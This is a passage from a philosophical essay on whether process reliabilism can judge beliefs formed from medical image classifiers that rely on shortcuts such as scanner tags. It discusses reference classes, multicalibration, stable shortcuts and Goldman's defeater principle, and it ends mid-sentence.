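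Changing the input gives better evidence. Removing the watermark or breaking its link with dogs revealed which networks relied on it, and swapping the side markers on chest X-rays did the same for the COVID-19 detectors. But engineers cannot use such a test to distinguish the two versions of M by their labels alone, because both versions always give the same labels. They would have to look inside the network. They could keep the tag fixed, alter the lungs in the picture and measure the quantity that the network compares with zero, which would change only in the adding version. In a trained network with millions of weights, they would first have to find that quantity, and the network may compute something between a switch and a sum.

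### The same mechanism in different hospitals

Even if engineers overcame all these problems and could describe S perfectly, down to the effect of every unit, their description would be the same at a hospital where S was right 95 per cent of the time as at one where it was right 10 per cent of the time.

Lyons leaves that difference to the separate problem of choosing an environment, but his account of lighting shows why process and environment are easy to confuse. Dim light can make vision less reliable partly because the eye receives different images in dim light than in bright light, and the same algorithm may handle the dim-light images badly and the bright-light images well. Dim light belongs in the type because it also affects psychological variables such as contrast, whereas a hospital's routine for assigning scanners affects only how often a tag appears with disease.

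A reliabilist might add the missing fact to the description, so that the type becomes "reading a tag that tracks the disease". Processes of that type are reliable, but the description now includes the success it was supposed to explain, much as "belief based on adequate evidence" already settles which beliefs are justified.

Knowing how a classifier works tells people which facts they need to predict its accuracy. Someone who knew how S worked could predict its accuracy at a new hospital, without testing it, from how often the tag agrees with the diagnosis there. To predict C's accuracy, she would need to know whether the disease looks the same on that hospital's X-rays. But in either case she would have to choose a hospital first.

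## Giving up a single fixed reference class

Perhaps nobody has to choose a single range, such as one hospital, for all of a classifier's users. A reliabilist could let the range vary with the belief being assessed or with the person assessing it, or she could require a classifier to do well on many ranges at once.

### Cases near the actual one

Buijsman, who argued against measuring reliability over all possible inputs, would measure it over cases similar to the one in which the particular belief was formed. If a radiologist reads "disease" on the screen and believes it, the relevant cases are those where the input is close to her patient's scan and either the classifier's output or the correct answer is similar to "disease". He also requires that the classifier's success in these cases not be accidental.

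The restriction on outputs makes sense because many models are better with some labels than with others. Buijsman cites image classifiers that recognize teapots, cats and hammers well but do badly on screens and printers. With only two labels, the restriction removes just the patients whom the classifier correctly calls healthy, but this can change its measured accuracy a lot. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and a classifier correctly classifies 19 of them and 931 of the other 980. Its accuracy is 95 per cent, but without the 931 it falls to 19 out of 69, or 28 per cent. That is much closer to what the radiologist needs to know, which is how likely a patient labelled "disease" is to be ill (19 out of 68).

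The reason for counting missed cases is less clear. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a cautious classifier says "disease" only for the 200 clearest cases, all of whom are ill. Its reliability on Buijsman's range is 40 per cent because it misses the other 300, yet anyone who believes one of its "disease" verdicts is right. A reliabilist could stop counting missed cases and keep the rest of the proposal.

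The restriction on inputs needs a measure of closeness. Buijsman gives an example from work that looks for the smallest change to an input that would alter a program's output:

distance between *x* and *x′* = the sum, over every variable *k*, of |*x*ₖ − *x′*ₖ| / MADₖ

Here MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of variable *k*, which is the median distance of the members of some population from that population's median value of *k*. Dividing by it stops variables measured in large numbers from dominating. If the MAD is 10 years for age and $20,000 for income, two loan applicants who differ by 5 years and $4,000 are 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 apart.

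For a scan, the variables are pixels. Suppose a scan has a million pixels, the two scanner tags differ in 400 of them, and exactly half of all scans carry each tag. In each of those 400 pixels, the median lies midway between the two tags' values, so the MAD is half the difference between them. Swapping the tag therefore adds 2 to the distance for each pixel, or 800 in total. Now suppose the same patient is scanned again a minute later, and each pixel changes by a tenth of its MAD on average. The second scan is 100,000 away from the first, so any range wide enough to include it also includes the first scan with its tag swapped. C, which uses the lungs, gives the same answer to the original and the swapped version. S, which uses only the tag, gives them opposite answers, and since the diagnosis is the same, it is right about exactly one of them. If every scan in the range has a tag-swapped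 counterpart with equal weight, S is 50 per cent reliable.

This verdict depends on the radius, though it looks like the one that critics of shortcuts want. Within a distance of 500, no scan has a swapped tag and nearly every scan shows the same lungs. S is then close to 100 per cent reliable if it is right about this patient and close to 0 if it is wrong. The same is true of C, unless the scan is near its borderline. This is the single case problem again. To avoid it, Buijsman requires a range of some minimum size. That deals with Lyons's man who works out 2 × 2 by adding, because nearby problems such as 2 × 3 also count. But Buijsman describes finding the right size as a balancing act between ranges that are too small and too large, and doesn't say what that size is.

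The verdict also depends on whether swapping the tag counts as a plausible change. If we treat the tag as part of the fixed background, as Buijsman treats the red spot on the parent bird's beak, then no radius, however large, includes a case with a swapped tag. S then passes for any sick patient who has tag A and whose neighbors are mostly sick, even at the hospital where S is right only 10 per cent of the time.

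The distances also depend on which population is used to calculate the median and the MAD. If 501 of 1,000 scans carry tag A instead of 500, the median of each tag pixel becomes tag A's value. More than half the scans then match the median, so the MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero. An engineer could replace the zero with a small positive number, but that number would determine how far swapping the tag moves a scan. Describing scans by a few variables, such as the tag, the size of the pale patch and the patient's age, instead of by pixels would change the distances again.

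So the proposal meets Conee and Feldman's demand for a principled rule only after someone has fixed the variables, the population, the radius and the background, and several of these choices can reverse the verdict on S. The ban on accidental success doesn't settle the verdict either. Buijsman suggests that training can make success non-accidental, but leaves a fuller account for later. On that reading, S's success at hospitals like the one where it was trained is not accidental. A stricter reading might exclude S, but its defenders would have to explain what is accidental about relying on a tag.

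Buijsman compares his range with safety, a condition on knowledge. Roughly, a belief is safe if the person doesn't hold it falsely in any close case. *Solving the Current Generality Problem* points out that safety still requires typing processes, since only close cases in which the person forms the belief in the same way count. If the radiologist might easily have asked a colleague instead of reading the screen, someone still has to decide whether asking would count as the same way of forming the belief.

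### Letting the context choose

In 1995 the philosopher Mark Heller called it unreasonable to demand a general principle for choosing process types, because people use the word "reliable" well without one. *Reliabilism and Relativism* (2015) recounts his example of a car that almost always starts when he turns the key. Each start belongs to many types, such as starting in the morning and starting in normal conditions, but nobody needs a theory of types to tell this car from an unreliable one. On Heller's view, which is a form of contextualism, the speaker's context determines which type "the process" refers to, much as it determines which cat someone means by "the cat is on the mat".

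Conee and Feldman agree that context affects how reliable a process must be to count as reliable, but they deny that context usually selects a process type. It can do so when a speaker has just listed the options. Suppose Jones says he can start his old car by rolling it downhill, jump-starting it, or praying before he turns the key. If he then jump-starts it and calls the process reliable, everyone knows which type he means. But if he says that Smith knows there is a maple nearby, he may have no process in mind, and his remark can still be true. He may also have the wrong process in mind, as when he sees Smith identify a bird after a brief glimpse in bad light and calls her belief unjustified, although she recognized the bird by its song.

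Heller wrote about types of process, but a contextualist could treat ranges the same way. Suppose S's developer calls it reliable, thinking of hospitals that send suspected cases to scanner A, and a clinician at a hospital that assigns scanners at random says it isn't. Both claims can be true, since S is right 95 per cent of the time in the first setting and 50 per cent in the second. This explains much ordinary disagreement about classifiers. The developer and the clinician would probably accept both figures if they stated their ranges.

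It helps less when they are on the phone about one patient and want to know whether to believe S's output of "disease". If they have different ranges in mind, the conversation doesn't select one. If they both wrongly assume that the clinician's hospital also sends suspected cases to scanner A, they will settle on the 95 per cent figure. "She is justified in believing it" would then be true in their conversation, although her belief comes from a process no more reliable than a coin flip.

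*Reliabilism and Relativism* raises a similar objection to Heller and offers a repair. The relevant type is the one that would best explain the belief given the evaluator's purposes, whether or not the evaluator realizes it. A jury deciding who was to blame for a crash at a roundabout needs to know about the driver's impatience, while an official trying to prevent more crashes there needs to know about the traffic. Either could overlook the explanation they need. If we extend this to ranges, the purpose of the phone call is to treat a patient at the clinician's hospital, so the 50 per cent figure matters even if nobody on the call knows it. A manager choosing one product for a network of hospitals has a different purpose and should use the figure for the whole network.

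This is a better view, but a purpose often doesn't determine a single range. Someone who wants to treat this patient well has a reason to look at the hospital's record, and also at S's record on patients of the same age or with similar lungs. The paper itself denies that we can always work out the best explanation from the context. So even when a belief is definitely justified or definitely unjustified, the repair can fail to supply the single type that Conee and Feldman require. On the repaired view, the radiologist's belief can also be justified relative to the manager's purposes and unjustified relative to the clinician's. That may be acceptable, but the reliabilist then has to give up a single answer about whether her belief is justified.

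### Calibration and multicalibration

Roth and Tolbert (2025) distinguish the reference class problem for one individual from the same problem for many predictions at once. They illustrate the first with a well-known puzzle. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 former Boy Scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99 per cent judging by the whole crowd, 10 per cent judging by the Scouts and about 33 per cent judging by the Canadians. (These exact numbers give Alfred away. Nine payers and two payers make 11, but only 10 people paid, so someone in both groups paid, and that can only be him. With 11 payers the puzzle works.)

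The second problem arises when two models that score everyone both fit the data on every reference class anyone has checked but give many people very different scores. Roth and Tolbert concede that the first problem has no general solution but argue that the second does.

Their argument uses the idea of calibration. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, defines it for models that output a risk score *r* between 0 and 1 instead of a label. Scores are calibrated if, for every *r*,

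probability of the outcome, given score *r* = *r*

So about 30 per cent of the patients who score 0.3 should turn out to be ill. As Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, points out, this can hold for a hospital's patients as a whole while the scores are too high for older patients and too low for the patients of one clinic. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, therefore proposed multicalibration. Scores are multicalibrated for a collection of groups if, for every group *G* in the collection and every *r*,

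probability of the outcome, given score *r* and membership of *G* ≈ *r*

The groups can overlap. One patient may belong to the groups for women, people over 65 and patients at the small hospital, so engineers can't simply recalibrate the scores for each group separately.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead start from any model and correct it step by step:

1. For each group and each score, compare the score with the share of those people who have the outcome.
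2. If the two differ by more than a chosen tolerance, move those people's scores by the difference.
3. Check all the groups again, because the move may have upset an overlapping group, and stop when no large differences remain.

The corrections must eventually end, even if fixing one group's scores makes another group's scores wrong. The squared error is the average of (score − outcome)², with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. If a share *μ* of the population has scores that are too high by *d* on average, lowering those scores by *d* reduces the squared error by *μd*². The squared error starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0. So if every correction involves at least a share *μ* of people and a difference of at least *ε*, there can be at most 1/(*με*²) corrections.

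Suppose the network with a large and a small hospital has 2,000 patients, half of them ill, with 1,800 at the large hospital and 200 at the small one. At the small hospital, the tag carries no information. A model whose only input is the tag gives 0.905 to everyone with tag A and 0.095 to everyone with tag B.

| Patients | Number | Number ill | First score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
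| Large hospital, tag A | 900 | 855 | 0.905 | 0.95 |
| Large hospital, tag B | 900 | 45 | 0.095 | 0.05 |
| Small hospital, tag A | 100 | 50 | 0.905 | 0.50 |
| Small hospital, tag B | 100 | 50 | 0.095 | 0.50 |

The first scores are calibrated across the network, since 905 of the 1,000 patients with tag A are ill. But they are badly wrong at the small hospital, where the procedure lowers the scores of patients with tag A by 0.405 and raises those of patients with tag B by the same amount. It then makes two corrections of 0.045 at the large hospital. Together, these changes reduce the squared error from 0.086 to 0.068.

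At the small hospital, the corrected scores don't distinguish ill patients from healthy ones, but adding groups can change that. Suppose the collection also includes the patients whose lungs look diseased to C and those whose lungs don't. If C is right about 85 per cent of the sick and 85 per cent of the healthy, then 85 of the 100 patients at the small hospital whose lungs look diseased are ill. The procedure therefore raises their score from 0.50 to 0.85 and lowers the others' to 0.15, so the model now uses the lungs at a hospital where the tag is useless.

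### Reconciling two models

Roth and Tolbert apply the same kind of correction to two models that disagree. Suppose there are 100 patients to whom the first model gives a much higher score than the second, and that each gets 0.8 from the first and 0.4 from the second. If 45 of them turn out to be ill, the first model is too high by 0.35 and the second too low by 0.05. Lowering the first model's scores for these patients by 0.35 makes it more accurate and brings the two models closer together. Repeating this for each remaining group of patients on whom the models disagree leaves two models that give nearly the same score to nearly everyone.

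This takes a feasible amount of data. Roth and Tolbert estimate that, ignoring constant factors, about 34,000 cases would be enough to make two fairly good models agree to within 0.05 on 95 per cent of people. In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) tried the procedure on five public datasets, including records of criminal defendants and applicants for credit. It quickly made pairs of similarly accurate models give almost identical predictions.

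But two models can agree and both be uninformative. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein 2023), which introduced the procedure, compares two worlds. In one, every day has a 50 per cent chance of rain. In the other, God decided before time began which days would be rainy, choosing half of them at random. Someone who has only the dates and a record of past rain can't tell these worlds apart, and if two forecasters both say 50 per cent, the procedure has nothing to reconcile. Yet in the second world the true chance of rain on any given day is 0 or 1, so the procedure guarantees agreement but not truth, as Roth and colleagues point out.

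### Reliability on many classes

A multicalibrated model gives a reliabilist more than either of the flexible ranges did. If a radiologist believes "disease" only when the score is at least 0.9, about 90 per cent or more of those beliefs are true in every group in the collection. The tolerance can matter for small groups, but otherwise she doesn't have to know which group is the right one. Dutant and Olsson noted this way to avoid the problem, in which all the eligible types are reliable. With the first scores in the table, she would believe "disease" of 100 patients at the small hospital and be wrong about 50. With the corrected scores, she would form no such beliefs there, and 95 per cent of those she formed at the large hospital would be true.

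Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that if a lender gave every member of a group the group's average chance of repaying a loan, the scores would be perfectly calibrated for the group but wouldn't identify any of its well-qualified applicants. This is unfair to those applicants, but it needn't be a problem for a reliabilist, since a lender who forms beliefs only from high scores would form few beliefs about them.

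Most classifiers on sale aren't multicalibrated, so a reliabilist also needs a verdict on those. She could say that a belief is justified if the process is reliable on every class in the collection that contains the case. Suppose the collection consists of the whole network and each hospital, and the threshold is 90 per cent. S is 90.5 per cent reliable on the whole network and 95 per cent reliable at the large hospital, so it passes for patients there. It fails for patients at the small hospital, where it is only 50 per cent reliable. These verdicts seem right, and they come from a general rule that nobody adjusted to fit each case and that uses no notion of evidence.

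To apply the rule, we still have to choose a collection of classes. If we add the class of patients about whom S and C disagree, S is only 77 per cent reliable for those at the large hospital, so beliefs about them become unjustified. If we add both the class of patients whose tags agree with their diagnoses and the class whose tags disagree, S is reliable only for the patients it classifies correctly. A company could also leave the small hospital out of the collection, which would have much the same effect as leaving it out of an intended-use statement.

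### Populations nobody sampled

The correction procedure compares scores with outcomes in a sample, so its guarantees hold for the distribution that the sample came from. They can also hold after some changes to that distribution. Suppose the small hospital grows until it has half the network's patients. The corrected scores in the table remain accurate, because patients with a given tag at a given hospital are still ill as often as before. Statisticians call this covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the chance of the outcome for each input doesn't. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives conditions under which multicalibration still holds after such a shift. Roughly, the collection must be rich enough to describe how the mix has changed.

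A change in how the large hospital assigns its scanners has a different effect. If it starts assigning them at random, only half of its patients with tag A will be ill, but the model will still give them a score of 0.95. The model was multicalibrated even though it had always relied on a shortcut.

Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) prove in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* that, under certain conditions, a model calibrated in each of several settings can't be relying on a spurious correlation. The scanner tags show why this might work. Suppose the tag agrees with the diagnosis 95 per cent of the time at one hospital and 10 per cent at another, and the model doesn't know which hospital a scan came from. If it scores patients by the tag alone, tag A should get 0.95 at the first hospital and 0.10 at the second, so the model can be calibrated at both only by ignoring the tag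 and giving everyone 0.5. Scores of 0.85 and 0.15 based on C's reading of the lungs are also calibrated at both.

Withholding the hospital's name matters as much as adding the second hospital, since a model given the name could still use the tag by reversing how it interprets it at the second hospital. The two hospitals must also assign their scanners by different routines, or comparing them would not reveal the shortcut. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and Liu, 2024) extends multicalibration to groups defined by labels as well as inputs, so that it can help when the relation between inputs and labels changes. Someone still has to decide which changes the groups should represent.

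### Calibration on every group

A reliabilist can't avoid choosing a collection of groups by including every group. Hu explains that for any imperfect model, there is a group containing just the people about whom it makes errors, and its scores aren't calibrated for that group. Only a perfect model is calibrated on every group, so a reliabilist who required this would have to count every imperfect classifier as unreliable. Beebe's rule collapsed for the same reason, because some of the groups are defined using the answer.

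Hu criticises the idea that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for people in different groups. In her example, Emily is a 20-year-old white woman with a risk score of 8 out of 10. Among people with that score, the outcome occurs in 80 per cent of white people, 80 per cent of 20-year-olds, 67.5 per cent of women and 70 per cent of 20-year-old white women. The scores are calibrated by race and by age but not by sex, so it is unclear what Emily's 8 means. Adding sex and every combination of race, age and sex to the collection of calibrated groups would remove this conflict, but Emily belongs to other groups too. Hu concludes that multicalibration makes progress only to the extent that it approaches a solution to the reference class problem.

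That criticism is slightly too strong for the many-predictions problem, where the procedure does remove disagreements without anyone first finding the right class for each person. It is fair in Emily's case, and reliabilists who ask about justification are usually asking about one belief.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also accept that calibration on every group would require essentially perfect predictions. They suggest requiring it instead on every sufficiently large group that a small computation, such as a short list of conditions or a small decision tree, can pick out from the data. This excludes "patients about whom S is wrong" unless such a computation can identify them from their records. The groups that remain matter because a model that is wrong about one of them has missed something it could have learned.

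This is the most principled collection available, and it improves on Salmon's ban because rewording a description doesn't make a hard computation easy. But the limit on the computation is adjustable. A decision tree with three questions might miss a group that a tree with four would find, and a clinic that treats one in 10,000 patients may be too small to count. The amount of data needed is another problem. Okoroafor reports that it grows with the cube of the precision, so cutting the permitted error to a tenth takes about 1,000 times as many cases. For some collections, measuring how far a finished model is from multicalibration is even harder than training a multicalibrated one, which makes it difficult for a regulator to check a company's product.

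Unlike an engineer, who can set these limits according to her budget, a reliabilist has no such reason to prefer one limit to another. If the limit depended on the best available computers, a radiologist could lose her justification because someone built a faster machine, even though her patients, her classifier and its record had stayed the same.

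## Whether shortcut cases show only an unstated reference class

S has an excellent record at some hospitals, yet few people would want a doctor to base a diagnosis on it. This may suggest that a classifier has to be right for the right reasons as well as usually right. If so, reliabilism has a problem whichever reference class it uses, because it judges a process only by how often it leads to true beliefs. But a reliabilist can reply that examples like S only seem to show this because people describe them without saying which cases "reliable" covers.

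### The deflationary argument

The reply goes as follows:

1. A classifier that relies on a shortcut seems reliable, yet it seems unfit to justify anyone's belief.
2. People who call it reliable have one class of cases in mind, usually the test distribution. People who call it unfit have another in mind, such as scans from a hospital with a different routine.
3. A classifier can be right about nearly every case in one class and wrong about many in another, so the two judgments don't conflict once we name both classes.
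4. A counterexample to reliabilism would have to be an unjustified belief whose process is reliable over the class that matters for it.
5. So shortcut cases are not counterexamples to reliabilism.

This argument is deflationary because it is meant to dissolve a puzzle instead of solving it. It works well for an example from Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, about a COVID-19 detector that misclassifies SARS as COVID-19. Suppose the detector flags every patient who has either disease and nobody else. Then 99 per cent of its positive results are correct at a hospital with 100 COVID-19 patients and one SARS patient, but only half are correct at a hospital with 100 of each. Once we have both figures, nothing seems left to explain.

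A reliabilist who accepts this conclusion still has the generality problem, because it doesn't determine which reference class matters for a radiologist's belief. The conclusion would only mean that shortcuts don't add a second problem.

### Rival definitions of a shortcut

The best support for the deflationary argument is Geirhos and colleagues' definition of a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails in harder conditions. If that is all a shortcut is, anyone who says that S relies on one is already comparing S's accuracy on two distributions.

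Not all researchers use that definition. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) list two others in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. On a causal definition, a shortcut is a feature whose correlation with the label isn't causal, so it becomes unreliable when the data-generating process changes. On a robustness definition, a shortcut is a feature that small, deliberate changes to the input can easily disrupt.

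These definitions can classify the same feature differently. Changing the few pixels in the tag can fool S, but small changes might fool C as well, and then some of the lung features C uses would also be shortcuts on the robustness definition. The causal definition matters more here because a feature could be non-causal and still never fail. If people object to shortcuts because they are non-causal, they aren't thinking of a second class of cases, and step 2 is wrong.

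Li and colleagues offer their own definition, which compares two features for a given model. To apply it to the tag and the diagnosis, assume that each scan contains enough detail to settle the diagnosis, and take pairs of scans in which one of the two features differs and the other doesn't. If two patients have the same diagnosis but different tags, a model should give them the same label. If they have different diagnoses but the same tag, it should give them different labels. For this comparison, the "shortcut bias" works out as

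bias = ½ × (share of same-diagnosis pairs that get different labels + share of different-diagnosis pairs that get the same label)

S gets every such pair wrong, so its bias is 1, the highest possible. This is true whether the tag agrees with the diagnosis 50 or 99 per cent of the time, since only the pairs where they conflict count. The definition therefore doesn't compare two distributions, but it gives all the weight to cases that may be very rare. A deflationist can say that these cases are just another reference class.

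Oddly, the definition makes the tag a shortcut even for C, which ignores it. C gives two sick patients different labels when it is right about exactly one of them, which happens 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 25.5 per cent of the time. It gives a sick patient and a healthy one the same label equally often. Its bias is therefore 0.255, and any bias above zero is enough. Li and colleagues prove that if some feature matches the labels perfectly, any model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut feature. They conclude that models almost inevitably risk shortcut learning. It seems at least as likely that the definition counts ordinary mistakes as shortcut learning, although the size of the bias still distinguishes S from C.

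Clark and colleagues use the causal definition but write that shortcut learning "is not inherently problematic" and that the trouble comes from unstable associations. In their example, a genetic disposition causes both the symptoms that lead to a diagnosis and unusual features in a patient's medical images. The features don't cause the diagnosis, so a model that uses them relies on a confounded association. But both links are biological and unlikely to change, so the model should work for other groups of patients, and it might be a useful substitute for expensive genetic tests. They add that a model that relies on a true cause or effect of the disease can also fail if the distribution of that feature changes.

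### A shortcut that keeps working

If instability is the only thing wrong with shortcuts, a perfectly stable one should be harmless. Suppose every hospital adopts the same protocol: nurses send patients to scanner A if they suspect the disease and to scanner B if they don't. Half the patients are sick, and the nurses are so accurate that the tag agrees with the diagnosis for 99 per cent of sick patients and 99 per cent of healthy ones, in every hospital, age group and month, for as long as anyone uses S.

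S is then 99 per cent accurate on the test distribution, on the deployment population and on any mix of hospitals, while C is right 85 per cent of the time. S still does badly on some classes, such as scans with swapped tags, but nobody will ever use it on those. Another such class is the 1 per cent of scans that S gets wrong, but nobody can pick those out without better information about the diagnosis. The verdict is the same for every realistic class, so an unstated class can't explain why some people would still object to S.

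It matters why the tag agrees with the diagnosis. Suppose staff assigned scanners by tossing coins, and the agreement were a coincidence. S's record would be 99 per cent, but its propensity to be right would be 50 per cent, so a reliabilist who understands reliability as a propensity can call S unreliable without mentioning shortcuts. The chance of 99 per cent agreement by coincidence is also less than one in 10²⁷⁰ over just 1,000 patients. The version with good nurses is a better test, because there S's record and its propensity agree.

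In that version, S's output in effect reproduces the nurse's judgment, which makes S less useful than it looks. A radiologist who has read the nurse's note learns nothing more from S, and if she treats the two as independent evidence, she will think the chance of error is about one in 10,000 when it is one in 100. But that is a mistake in how she combines her evidence, and it doesn't affect someone who believes S's output and has no other information. If that person would be justified in believing the nurse, it is hard to see why they wouldn't be justified in believing S's output.

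There may also be something morally wrong with using S. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) argues that reliability can justify believing a model that nobody can explain, but that some high-stakes uses also need a moral justification, which reliability doesn't supply. A patient might reasonably complain that the hospital X-rayed her lungs and then used a system that ignored them. That could be a good reason for the hospital to stop using S, even if her doctor was justified in believing its output.

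### Justification without knowledge

Vandenburgh thinks that shortcut cases reveal a further fault, which concerns knowledge. Someone looks at a stopped clock that shows 8:14 when it happens to be 8:14. Her belief is true, and it is justified because clocks are usually right, but she doesn't know the time. A doctor could be in a similar position if she believes a correct result from a COVID-19 detector that partly relies on the space above a patient's shoulders.

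The luck in the clock case comes from using a good method on a broken clock, whereas Vandenburgh says that the detector's method itself depends on luck. He therefore adds a comparison with the Blue Bus case, in which a bus causes a crash and the only evidence of who owns it is that the Blue Bus company runs 80 per cent of the city's buses. People who blame Blue Bus in such cases will usually be right, but they can't know that it was responsible, and a court shouldn't punish the company on that basis or stop looking for witnesses. Vandenburgh argues that trusting a classifier means believing it without further inquiry and acting on what it reports, so users should trust it only if it can give them knowledge.

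If this is right, step 2 of the deflationary argument is wrong about some shortcut cases. People who call S unfit may mean that it can't provide knowledge, rather than that it does badly elsewhere. The conclusion still holds, though. Goldman allows that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge, so his theory of justification doesn't have to explain what such a belief lacks.

The comparisons also fit the stable tag less well than they fit some other models. A stopped clock shows 8:14 whatever the time is, and the share of buses that Blue Bus runs is the same whoever caused the crash. But the tag varies with the diagnosis, since 99 per cent of healthy patients get tag B. Another of Vandenburgh's examples, a model that always answers "healthy", is closer to the Blue Bus case. If only 2 per cent of patients have a disease, that model is 98 per cent accurate but gives a doctor no information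 about any particular patient.

On Vandenburgh's view, a belief counts as knowledge only if it is safe, meaning that it could not easily have been wrong, so the verdict on S depends on which possible situations are nearby. He considers a model that tells gulls from warblers by whether there is water in the background, and he treats a warbler over water as a nearby possibility even if such pictures are rare. By that standard, a healthy patient with tag A is nearby too, so nobody gains knowledge from S. But when he discusses changes in the distribution, he suggests that a possibility is nearby only if it is probable enough, and he treats deliberate attacks on a model as remote where they seldom happen. Only one in 100 patients whom S labels "disease" is healthy, so if the cut-off were 5 per cent, a doctor could know from S that her patient was ill. A cut-off also brings back the reference class,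 because the probability of error depends on which patients are counted.

A reliabilist can go further and say that S is simply an instrument. A mercury thermometer responds to temperature through the length of a column of mercury, and nobody calls that a shortcut. In 1973, David Armstrong used thermometers to explain how a belief can count as knowledge by reliably indicating the truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he required the connection between belief and truth to hold by the laws of nature. The tag doesn't meet that standard, but neither do C's pale patches or most instruments that depend on people to install and maintain them.

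Animals also use cues of this kind. Smart and colleagues mention that dragonflies find water by looking for polarized light. Oil polarizes light much more strongly than water does, so dragonflies also land in pools of oil and get stuck. The cue's failure near oil doesn't seem to make it a poor guide at a lake with no oil for miles around. The stable tag is like the cue at that lake, except that the nurses make it reliable. The instrument reply seems right about the tag.

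### Norman the clairvoyant

Laurence BonJour described a similar case in 1980. He imagined Norman, who is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects but has no evidence for or against his or anyone else's having such a power. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York City. The belief is true and comes from his clairvoyance, but BonJour thought it would be irrational for Norman to hold it. If BonJour is right, a reliable process isn't enough for justification.

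Reliabilists and others have questioned this verdict. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, argues that BonJour's examples depend on a very questionable idea of epistemic rationality and responsibility. Wallis, in *Internalism and Irrationality*, objects that the examples rely on the false assumption that we can easily separate how things look to a person from his psychological processes.

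BonJour's objection is that Norman has no reason to think the source of his belief is reliable. Even if he is right, a classifier wouldn't meet that objection by using the lungs instead of a shortcut. Suppose a visitor to a hospital passes a screen that shows the word "disease" beside a name, and believes it with no idea what the system is. She is in much the same position as Norman, whether the screen shows the output of S or of C. A doctor who has studied S's record is in a much better position than Norman or the visitor, even though S never uses the lungs.

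Goldman discusses a case closer to the stable tag, in which a benevolent demon arranges the world so that wishful thinking usually leads to truth. If people noticed this and relied on the track record, he says, their beliefs would be justified in the ordinary way. The hard case is someone who believes what she wishes without relying on that record. Goldman considers accepting that she is justified, but he also suggests two ways to avoid that conclusion. One is to count only situations that nobody has arranged to match or conflict with the beliefs. The other is to judge her process by how reliable it is in our world.

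Both of these change the range. The hospitals in the example didn't adopt their protocol to keep S accurate, so S would still pass if we excluded arranged situations. If the company that sells S had persuaded them to adopt it for that purpose, S would fail, although it would be right about exactly the same patients. It seems strange that a doctor would lose her justification because of why the hospitals adopted a protocol.

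### Learning about the shortcut

Suppose a radiologist has relied on S for years, and a colleague she trusts tells her that it reads only the scanner tag. S is as accurate as before, but it isn't obvious that she is still justified in believing it.

Goldman revised his theory to deal with cases like this. He imagines a man whose parents tell him, falsely, that he had amnesia at seven and that his memories of that year are almost all mistaken. The man has excellent reason to trust them but goes on believing his memories, which are in fact accurate. Goldman thinks these beliefs are unjustified. He therefore proposes that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process and the person has no other reliable process available that would have led them not to hold the belief if they had used it too. He means processes such as recalling evidence they already have and working out what it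 implies. Gathering new evidence doesn't count, since a belief can be justified even if further research would overturn it.

On this principle, the effect of the colleague's news depends on what else the radiologist knows. If she doesn't know how nurses choose scanners, thinking it through should lead her to stop believing S, so she isn't justified if she carries on. Stopping means that over her next 100 patients she gives up about 99 true beliefs to avoid one false one. Goldman accepts a similar loss in the case of the man with the accurate memories. If she does know about the protocol and its record, the news is no reason to stop. If nobody has told her anything, but there is a report about the shortcut on the company's website that she hasn't read, she remains justified, because she would have to find it.

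This suggests another explanation of why S seems unfit to justify belief. Anyone who reads about S learns of the shortcut at the start, and may be judging what it would be like to believe S while knowing that it ignores the lungs, which the radiologist in the story often doesn't know. This explanation doesn't involve a second reference class, so the deflationary argument is at best incomplete. The explanation doesn't count against Goldman's revised theory either.

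A radiologist can lose her justification in the same way when there is no shortcut. Suppose an engineer shows her a heatmap of C in which the scanner tag is the brightest part of the scan. If she has good reason to trust heatmaps, she should stop believing C, even though C does read the lungs. Clark and colleagues found that heatmaps can highlight a conspicuous watermark whether or not the network learned to use it, so another radiologist who knew about their experiment could keep believing C. Clark and colleagues also warn that such methods can be right for the wrong reasons. A heatmap of S would be bright at the tag too, and it would lead people to the correct conclusion even if the tag were bright only because it has sharp edges.

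Goldman admits that "available" is vague. His principle has another gap, because the additional process must itself be reliable, and a reliabilist has to choose a range for that too. The rule "Stop believing a classifier if it ignores the organ it is supposed to assess" is good advice for most classifiers, since most shortcuts fail somewhere, but it is bad advice for S under the worldwide protocol.

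### Mechanism as evidence

A deflationist can say that the colleague's news is worrying because it is evidence that S will do badly on some class of patients, not because the shortcut is a fault in itself. Vandenburgh attributes a similar view to the philosopher Abhishek Mishra, who holds that signs that a model uses the wrong features matter only if those features make it unreliable in practice. Durán similarly offers his theory as an alternative to justifying outputs by looking inside the algorithm.

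Suppose there is a probability *q* that the hospitals will drop their protocol next year and assign scanners at random. S's expected accuracy is then

0.99 × (1 − *q*) + 0.50 × *q*

If *q* is 10 per cent, this is 94.1 per cent, still well above C's 85. S is the worse choice only if *q* is above 0.14/0.49, or about 29 per cent. Knowing how S works is very useful, because an engineer who had only the test scores wouldn't know to ask about the protocol. But once she has settled on a value for *q*, knowing the mechanism doesn't change the forecast further. In the stable case *q* is zero, so there is no failure for her to anticipate by knowing the mechanism.

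Vandenburgh gives a small example that supports this view, although he uses it to make a point about knowledge. A model has to report whether *x* is 0 or 1. It also receives an irrelevant number *y*, which is 0 or 1 too. It calculates

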